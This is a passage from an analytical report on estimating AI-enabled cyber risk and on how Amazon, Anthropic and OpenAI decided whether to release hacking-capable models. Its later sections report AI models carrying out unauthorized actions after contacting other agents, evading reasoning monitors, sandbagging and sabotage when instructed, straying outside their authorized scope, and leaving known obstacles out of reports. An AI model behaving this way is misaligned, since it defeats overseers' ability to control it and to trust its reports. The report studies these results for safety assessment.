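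If a test shows that the model writes at expert level, the figure rises to 5.4%. The network also works backwards, from outcomes to capabilities. If an email gets a click, the probability that the model writes at expert level rises from 60% to 87%.

The estimate depends on the arrows as much as on the numbers. The example has no arrow from writing quality to the filter, so it assumes that good writing doesn't affect whether an email gets through. If the filter lets through 20% of expert-level emails and 10% of the others, the estimate rises from 3.7% to 7.0%, and leaving out that arrow would understate the risk by almost half.

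Many of the numbers in a risk assessment have to come from experts, because data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce. An assessor can combine an expert's estimate with test results by treating the estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks a type of attack succeeds 30% of the time, and the assessor gives that opinion the weight of ten observations. If the attack then succeeds in six of ten tests, the combined estimate is nine out of 20, or 45%. Giving the opinion more weight reduces the effect of the tests. With a weight of 90 observations, the same results would raise the estimate only to 33%.

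Once a network exists, an assessor can change one input at a time to see which most influences the result, which can show where another test would be worth the money. But Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for converting an evaluation result into a probability, a step that a developer with a benchmark score needs. Their phishing network is an illustration, not a working assessment.

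Checking a network is also difficult, because there is no long record of AI-driven disasters to compare it with. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the network only the information available before a known event, such as the largely automated campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and seeing whether it predicts the event. They also warn that security companies, whose reports supply much of the data, may exaggerate threats to create demand. Someone also has to keep revising the diagram itself, because attackers change their methods.

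### Counting the same evidence twice

Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has reached a threshold, which is odds of 1 to 4. The model then passes a test that 80% of models over the threshold would pass, but only 20% of those below it would. A pass is four times as likely if the model is over the threshold, so it multiplies the odds by 4, making them 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. If the model passes a second, independent test of the same strength, the odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

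Now suppose the second test contains the same tasks under a different name. The model was bound to pass again, so the second result adds no information and the probability stays at 50%. An assessor who did not notice the overlap would still report 80%.

Real tests usually overlap partly. ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro all include flaws in the V8 engine, so a model that has learned an unusual amount about V8 could do well on all three. If the second pass multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 4, the probability is 67%. Similarly, a reader may count one finding twice when a tester publishes a result and the developer repeats it in a system card.

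Double counting can also make a model look too safe. Suppose each failed test divides the odds by 4. Starting from a probability of 20%, one failure lowers it to about 5.9%, and two independent failures lower it to about 1.5%. A panel that treats a threshold as ruled out when the probability is below 5% would then clear the model. But if both tests used the same poor prompts, the second failure adds no evidence and the probability stays at 5.9%. Another test with better elicitation would provide more evidence than several repeats.

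When two test results share a cause, such as "knowledge of V8" or "quality of the prompts", an assessor using a Bayesian network should add that cause as a separate node with arrows to both tests. The network then gives the second result less weight. This works only if the assessor knows what the tests have in common, so testers need to publish where their tasks came from and how the tests were set up, even when they keep the tasks secret.

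### From ability to expected loss

Even a reliable probability that a model has crossed a threshold says nothing about how much damage to expect. For that, an assessor has to follow the chain from an attempted attack to a loss. In this invented example, attackers try to use a model for a certain kind of attack 200 times a year:

| Term | Value | Evidence for it | How well tests inform it |
|---|---|---|---|
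| Attempts per year | 200 | Misuse reports and records of attacks | Hardly at all, because attackers decide |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 2% | Safeguard red-teaming and account monitoring | Partly, because real attackers adapt |
| Share of those that succeed | 5% | Benchmarks, cyber ranges and expert-led tests | Partly, because most tests have no defenders |
| Loss per success | $100 million | Past incidents | Hardly at all, especially for new kinds of attack |

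About four attempts a year get past the safeguards, and 5% of those succeed, or about one every five years. If each success causes $100 million in damage, the expected loss is $20 million a year. Benchmarks help estimate only one of the four terms, the 5% success rate, and a benchmark score can't simply be used as that rate. A model that solves half the tasks in a benchmark may succeed against far fewer than half of real companies, or against more than half if most of them have weak passwords.

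Losses also vary widely from year to year around this average. If successes occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 18%, and the losses in such a year would be $100 million or more. There would be no losses in the other years.

Multiplying four fixed numbers assumes they are independent, which is doubtful here. If a universal jailbreak became public, more people would try it and more attempts would get past the safeguards. If there were 1,000 attempts a year and half got through, the expected loss would be $2.5 billion. Even a 5% chance of such a year, which the simple chain leaves out, would raise the overall expected loss from $20 million to about $144 million and account for most of it.

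A release decision also depends on how much of the loss the model adds. If half of the successful attacks would have happened anyway with other tools, releasing the model adds only $10 million a year. This figure does not measure the developer's share of the blame.

### Nine models of cyber risk

Murray and colleagues have built chains of this kind for nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each chain multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage. The researchers first used historical data to estimate the risk without AI, then asked how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty. They measured difficulty by the time the fastest human team had needed on Cybench tasks, and by a ranking of the tasks in BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from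 programmes that pay people to report them.

The researchers tried to account for links between steps by having experts estimate the chance of success at each step on the assumption that the attacker had succeeded at the previous one. This matters because the steps require overlapping skills. If half of attackers succeed at each of two steps, 25% complete both when the steps are independent, but 50% do when the same attackers succeed at both. The researchers also sometimes left out evasion as a separate step because the estimates for other steps already covered it.

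The amount of work required seriously limits this method. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each human expert had to make 50 estimates. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five imaginary experts, and one real expert reviewed the results. In the ransomware scenario, which both the humans and the AI assessed, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI's.

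In seven of the nine scenarios, AI as it stood in late 2025 increased the expected loss. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, it reduced the loss. The researchers attribute the reduction partly to the AI estimator's assumption that the tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges it gave. When a baseline includes a small chance of enormous damage, leaving out the extreme cases lowers the average loss even if AI makes no difference to attackers, so the apparent benefit may not be real.

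None of the nine risk models has a term for safeguards, because the researchers assume that attackers have full access to the AI. This assumption suits open-weight models, but the developer of a closed model would have to add a term for the share of attempts that get past its safeguards, like the 2% in the invented example. The benchmarks also don't test social engineering, although several of the scenarios depend on it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

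### Do the numbers feign precision?

Goemans and colleagues stated their threshold in words because tying test results to a numerical one would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach". This is a strong objection, because a figure of $20 million looks like a measurement, and a reader who sees it in a summary may never learn that two of the four terms used to calculate it were close to guesses.

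Putting a range on each term shows how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose there are 100 to 1,000 attempts a year, 1% to 10% get past safeguards, 2% to 20% of those succeed, and each success causes a loss of $20 million to $500 million. The expected loss is then $400,000 a year if every term is at its lowest and $10 billion a year if every term is at its highest.

The four terms are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation: they draw a random value for each term, repeat this thousands of times, and look at the spread of the totals. If each range in the example covers 90% of the possibilities, and the terms are independent and follow lognormal distributions, the total lies between about $5 million and $820 million in 90% of cases. That is much narrower than the full range, but still far too wide to justify quoting a single figure.

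Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Two members of a safety panel may both call a risk "acceptable" when one expects ten attempts a year and the other expects 10,000, and neither will discover this unless they write the figures down. Expressing expert judgement in words leaves the same uncertainty in place but makes it harder to see.

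This is a good reason to use numbers in a discussion, but a weaker reason to base a release decision on them. A developer that would release a model at an expected loss of $5 million but withhold it at $820 million cannot decide from an estimate that spans both figures. Numbers are more reliable for comparing options. A safeguard that cuts the share of attempts that succeed from 2% to 1% halves the expected loss, whatever the number of attempts and the damage from each success, provided it changes neither. A developer can therefore use a chain of estimates to choose between two safeguards even when it cannot say whether either is sufficient.

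Even if every term were exact, someone would still have to decide how much loss is tolerable. Jackson and colleagues consider this a choice for society, not a statistical problem. They add that the people exposed to AI-enabled attacks mostly did not choose the risk and have little influence over the companies that make that choice.

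## Three release decisions compared

Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI each tested a model's hacking ability and made different release decisions. Amazon made an inability argument, judging Nova 2.0 Lite too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and released it with safeguards, so it had to argue that those safeguards would hold. Neither Amazon nor OpenAI gave an expected loss when explaining its decision.

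### Nova 2.0 Lite: below the threshold

Nova 2.0 Lite is a general-purpose reasoning model that Amazon sells to the public. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested it. Amazon built the model, set the threshold and employs the people who wrote the paper.

The evaluation began with knowledge tests. The model scored above 85% on question sets on security concepts and types of flaw, about the same as earlier Nova models or slightly better. This is weak evidence of danger, since someone can know every category of flaw without being able to exploit one.

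Nova 2.0 Lite did 7.5% better than Nova 1.0 Pro on Cybench's 40 CTF tasks. If that means percentage points, it solved three more tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement was on tasks labelled easy or very easy, and it came in a guided mode that splits each task into smaller questions.

The records of individual attempts are more informative. In one puzzle, the model noticed that the encryption used a prime number where it needed the product of two primes, and wrote a script that recovered the message. In another, it found the flaw and located the value in memory it had to change, but could not build a working exploit. It had similar trouble with other tasks that required corrupting memory or gaining extra privileges. These failures support Amazon's conclusion because its threshold concerns exploiting flaws as well as finding them.

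Krishna and colleagues sometimes describe these failures as good behaviour, as when they say the model analysed a target "while maintaining operational boundaries". This confuses inability with restraint. If the model couldn't write the exploit, its failure is not evidence of restraint, and if it held back, the test did not measure its full ability. Their account of the cyber tests doesn't mention testing a version of the model trained not to refuse, which is how OpenAI separates the two.

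Amazon's expert red team then used practice networks from Hack The Box, including private challenges whose solutions the model could not have seen. The testers first let the model work alone, then gave it extra context where it failed, and then worked alongside it. A separate agent tried to write malware that would get past modern defences. Testing people and the model together suits a threshold that concerns help to attackers. OpenAI reported no such test for Astra.

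The testers found only a marginal improvement in attacks on cloud systems, "within 10% of human baseline". This presumably means that people did at most 10% better with the model. But the testers were experts, and a novice might gain more because novices can do less alone. Krishna and colleagues also describe the threshold first as helping a "non-expert" and later as helping "moderately skilled actors". They do not report how many people or networks the 10% figure covers.

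Outside review was much stronger for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than for cyber. Nemesys Insights ran a study of these weapons with nearly 800 participants and found that the model improved the technical parts of planning a radiological attack, though not enough to cross the overall threshold. Amazon strengthened its filters in response. METR reviewed the tests of automated AI research. Krishna and colleagues name no outside reviewer for cyber, so their statement that external reviewers consider the model safe to release is weaker evidence of its safety in that domain.

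Amazon was probably right anyway. A model that gets stuck on standard exploitation puzzles is far from finding valuable new flaws, and even a large gain from better elicitation would probably not close that gap. The same evidence would not be enough for a model near the threshold.

### Mythos Preview: restricted to partners

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The executive order that created the federal review came about two months later.

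The outside evidence that month was less alarming than the restriction might suggest. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network it describes as small and weakly defended. That result does not show that the model would defeat a hardened target, and by itself it would fit OpenAI's High level better than Critical.

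Results from May support the restriction more strongly. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on almost half of the flaws, while the public models never did in the standard setup. A general release would have given the public an ability that no other available model had shown on that test. Holding the model back had an unusually large benefit because attackers could not get the same ability by switching to a competitor's model.

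That advantage was temporary. Mythos Preview solved about 17% of ExploitGym tasks in the spring, and Claude Opus 5, which ordinary customers can use, later scored 22.0%. The two tests had different limits, so the gap between the scores is unreliable, but the ability Anthropic had restricted was evidently reaching its general products within months. Customers get those products with safeguards on, and Anthropic continued to restrict the Mythos models, including Mythos 5 and 5.1.

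Restricting access and blocking dangerous requests have different weaknesses. A restriction works even against undiscovered jailbreaks, provided that the partners are trustworthy and keep their accounts secure. But it leaves out defenders who are not partners, probably including many small organizations with poor security. Outsiders also cannot test how well Anthropic chose its partners, although they can test a public model's refusals.

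Anthropic therefore restricted a model that, on the public evidence, was much weaker than the one OpenAI released to paying customers five months later. The decisions depended on which safeguards were ready and what else was on the market, as well as on what each model could do.

### Astra: 25 days from suspicion to determination

In its post of 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organizations, and planned to send its testing partners recommended controls for risky evaluations.

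The August pause was a response to what Astra might be able to do. It was separate from an earlier pause in training, which followed the Hugging Face break-in and was a response to what models had done. In that earlier pause, OpenAI stopped certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work, but held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. On 28 August it restarted the paused large frontier run, but it was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

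OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it formally declared Astra Critical. The company says new safety and security requirements were in place by then. But it did not publish its requirements for Astra's safeguards until 1 September, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had met the framework's condition for continuing development when it restarted the run.

In the intervening weeks, OpenAI collected the results it based its determination on: the perfect ExploitBench score, the recent browser flaws, the expert trials on a browser and an operating system, and Irregular's tests. In a single post on 1 September, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, although it had declined on the day of the announcement to say when it would, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful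 cyber tools*.

OpenAI released Astra in stages, but the first stage was short. InfoQ (2026) reports that Astra was available at first to a limited set of organizations and was rolling out to paying ChatGPT users and to developers through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's launch page scheduled this wider access for "the coming days". A few days is enough to catch technical faults or an obvious jailbreak, but not to learn how determined attackers will use a model. The separate limits on advanced cyber work did more to reduce the risk.

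After launch, the company extended the decision to more products. On 22 September it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it treated as High in cyber and gave the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. On 29 September it added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent has more time to do harm than a model that answers one request, so safeguards that are sufficient for the model may not be sufficient for the agent.

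### Why OpenAI and Irregular disagreed

OpenAI found that Astra could exploit "many" hardened systems, while Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. The system card reports both findings without reconciling them. The two sets of tests may have differed in targets, effort or definitions.

The different targets may explain part of it. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system kernel. Irregular used current off-the-shelf products, and on at least one phone Astra had to reverse-engineer the system's components to find a flaw. Working without source code is slower, and phones have several layers of defence. Both testers included browsers, but Irregular switched off the content sandbox, so Astra did not have to escape it.

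Effort probably explains more. OpenAI's browser trial lasted 41 hours, with web access and up to 64 subagents, while Irregular kept Astra off the public internet. Spending 41 hours on each of Irregular's 226 challenges, one after another, would take more than a year. Irregular could run them in parallel, but giving each one this much computing power would be expensive. Irregular does not report its budget per challenge, so this explanation is a guess.

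Astra's first browser exploit worked on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, so Irregular would presumably not have counted that target as fully hardened. The second exploit worked on the official release, which is hard to exclude under any ordinary definition of "fully hardened", unless Irregular reserves the term for systems with extra protections that most users don't have.

The two findings also carry different weight. A single verified exploit disproves the claim that Astra can't break into a fully protected product, but repeated failures can't prove that claim, because another tester might succeed with more time. Irregular's results are still relevant to whether Astra can do this against "many" systems, since 140 of its 226 challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI's publicly described expert trials cover two products. Beyond those trials, OpenAI relied on benchmarks and on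 the zero-days that Astra found elsewhere. One of these zero-days, in a widely used cloud database, let someone without a login read and change any data.

OpenAI resolved the conflict cautiously. It did not use Irregular's conclusion as a reason to leave Astra at High, which would have allowed weaker safeguards. This was sensible for the same reason that the "cannot rule out" rule is.

The same disagreement recurred with GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae reports that the newer model found unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app access private data on a popular phone system without permission. Yet neither GPT-6.2 model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. Even a model with a 22% chance of solving each of the 15 would solve none about 2.5% of the time. The repeated result makes it less likely that the disagreement arose only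 because Irregular had too little time with the first Astra. A lasting difference in budgets or definitions is more plausible.

### What AISI's December result adds

When OpenAI launched Astra, the only outside test of cyber capability it reported was Irregular's. The system card's launch edition lists AISI's work under alignment and monitorability (how easily people can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions). AISI published its Zero Energy results 89 days after the launch, so they could not have influenced the public case for release.

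The tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) bear mainly on the second way a model can meet the Critical threshold, which is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given a broad goal. The paper describes a network with no intentionally planted route to compromise, so the models had to plan the attack themselves. OpenAI's expert trials are better evidence for the first way, which concerns zero-day exploits.

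The match is imperfect because the router error put the models inside the network, so they did not carry out the attack from start to finish, and because old patches and disabled protections make it debatable whether "hardened" applies. CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI considers the findings evidence of substantial progress but wants them interpreted with nuance.

The result therefore makes OpenAI's determination look sounder than it did in September, but it does not settle the argument with Irregular, because a model can take over an office network by chaining weaknesses and still fail against a well-protected phone. The result also surprised AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", according to Engadget. A developer that waited for independent confirmation would not have strengthened its safeguards until December.

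### How OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient

Astra's Critical rating did not prevent its release. To release it, OpenAI had to find that the safeguards made the remaining risk low enough, and the evidence for this was more mixed than the evidence of Astra's capability.

The favourable evidence included Astra's better refusal rate, the four outside teams that found no qualifying jailbreak, and the tests of its conduct. One of those tests gave models a chance to join a message board apparently used by other AI agents. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to communicate in 84% of the runs in which it found the board and carried out a specified unauthorized action in 52%. Astra tried to communicate in 27% and never carried out the action.

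OpenAI also published evidence of weaknesses in its safeguards. Its monitor for unauthorized actions runs alongside the model and doesn't check each action before it happens. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss problems and that harm can occur before it intervenes. When a developer's software sends requests that keep no record of earlier ones, the monitor can raise an alert but can't connect the requests or pause the conversation. The separate monitor for misuse performed about as well as GPT-5.5's in offline tests, but any misuse it missed could do far more damage with Astra than with GPT-5.5.

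Astra also has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over how it writes its reasoning, which is a problem for monitors that read that reasoning. When OpenAI told the models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, in reasoning of similar length. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. These results do not show that Astra would do either unprompted. Monitors that also see a model's actions do better, and in one test they caught every attack on a decoy.

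If a model can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being noticed, it could undermine a finding that it is below a threshold, because that finding depends on its failures being genuine. A finding that a model is Critical would still hold, since a model cannot fake a working browser exploit.

OpenAI does not explain how it weighed these results. The system card summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, omitting details that might help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group used the full report to make its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI published the final decision and much of the evidence, but not the group's recommendation, any disagreement among its members, or the level of risk they considered acceptable.

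The order behind the federal review does not mention approving safeguards, so the decision that the remaining risk was low enough belonged to OpenAI.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The problem was the model's conduct, which a lower score on a hacking benchmark would not have fixed. The lighter GPT-6.1 Sol evidently went on sale, since Infobae reports that its successor kept the same prices.

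The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a planned flagship release over alignment. It also left outsiders with less to examine, because developers normally publish a system card when they release a model.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs that it recognized tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

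It is unclear where OpenAI drew the line between the two versions. Straying outside an authorized scope is more directly dangerous than giving an incomplete report, so it is reasonable that the first problem stopped a release and the second did not. But a model that recognizes tests more often may look better behaved than it is. Thezvi argues that if awareness of testing keeps growing, similar scores from one version to the next mean that OpenAI is losing ground. The concern is fair, but similar scores alone cannot confirm it.

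In November, OpenAI also rated a much cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical along with GPT-6.2 Astra. Eight weeks earlier, in September, it had rated GPT-6 Sol High. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of Astra's price, and it exploited recent browser flaws almost as often as Astra did. OpenAI presents it as a model for everyday work.

Critical is the framework's top level, so GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same label as GPT-6 Astra and any stronger successor. Thezvi suggests a fifth level might help. Without one, no new threshold will force OpenAI to reconsider its cyber safeguards as its models improve, so the company has to notice for itself when protections designed for one Critical model are too weak for the next.

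GPT-6.2 Astra did cross a threshold in another domain: it was the first model OpenAI released to the public that reached High for AI self-improvement. Before expanding the model's use inside the company, OpenAI created Control Room, a central system that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them. This safeguard also matters for cyber, because a model doing research inside a laboratory works close to the systems meant to contain it.

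### Judgements that outsiders cannot check

In every case, the developer chose most of the tests, interpreted the results and set the terms of access. Outside testers contributed evidence about Mythos Preview and the Astra models, but had no vote on either company's decision. The hardest step to verify was usually the last, in which the company judged whether the risk from a measured ability was acceptable.

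| Model | Judgement that settled the decision | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2.0 Lite | The help it gives attackers is not "material" | The number and skill of the testers, and their results with and without the model |
| Mythos Preview | Selected partners can use it safely, but general access is too risky | The rules for choosing partners, and a record of flaws fixed and accounts misused |
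| GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The full Safeguards Report, the advisory group's recommendation and a stated limit on risk |
| GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra | One model's conduct ruled out release and the other's did not | Both models' results on the same alignment tests, with a pass mark set beforehand |

If the capability findings for Mythos Preview and Astra were wrong, they were too cautious. A company can accept a cautious finding more easily when it can still release the model in some form. The Critical label delayed OpenAI by several weeks and required considerable work on safeguards, but a finding that those safeguards were insufficient would have stopped the launch. Outside scrutiny is therefore most valuable when safeguards are assessed, which is where Astra had the least of it. Nobody independent published a view on whether its safeguards as a whole were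 sufficient.

Some secrecy is necessary because a full account of how safeguards fail would help people defeat them. But a company can show confidential material to a few outsiders without publishing it. For biology, OpenAI gave selected third parties its detailed attack scenarios for feedback and validation. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders to prepare for its Critical level. OpenAI mentions no similar step in its description of the cyber scenarios, although cyber was the domain where Astra had already reached Critical.
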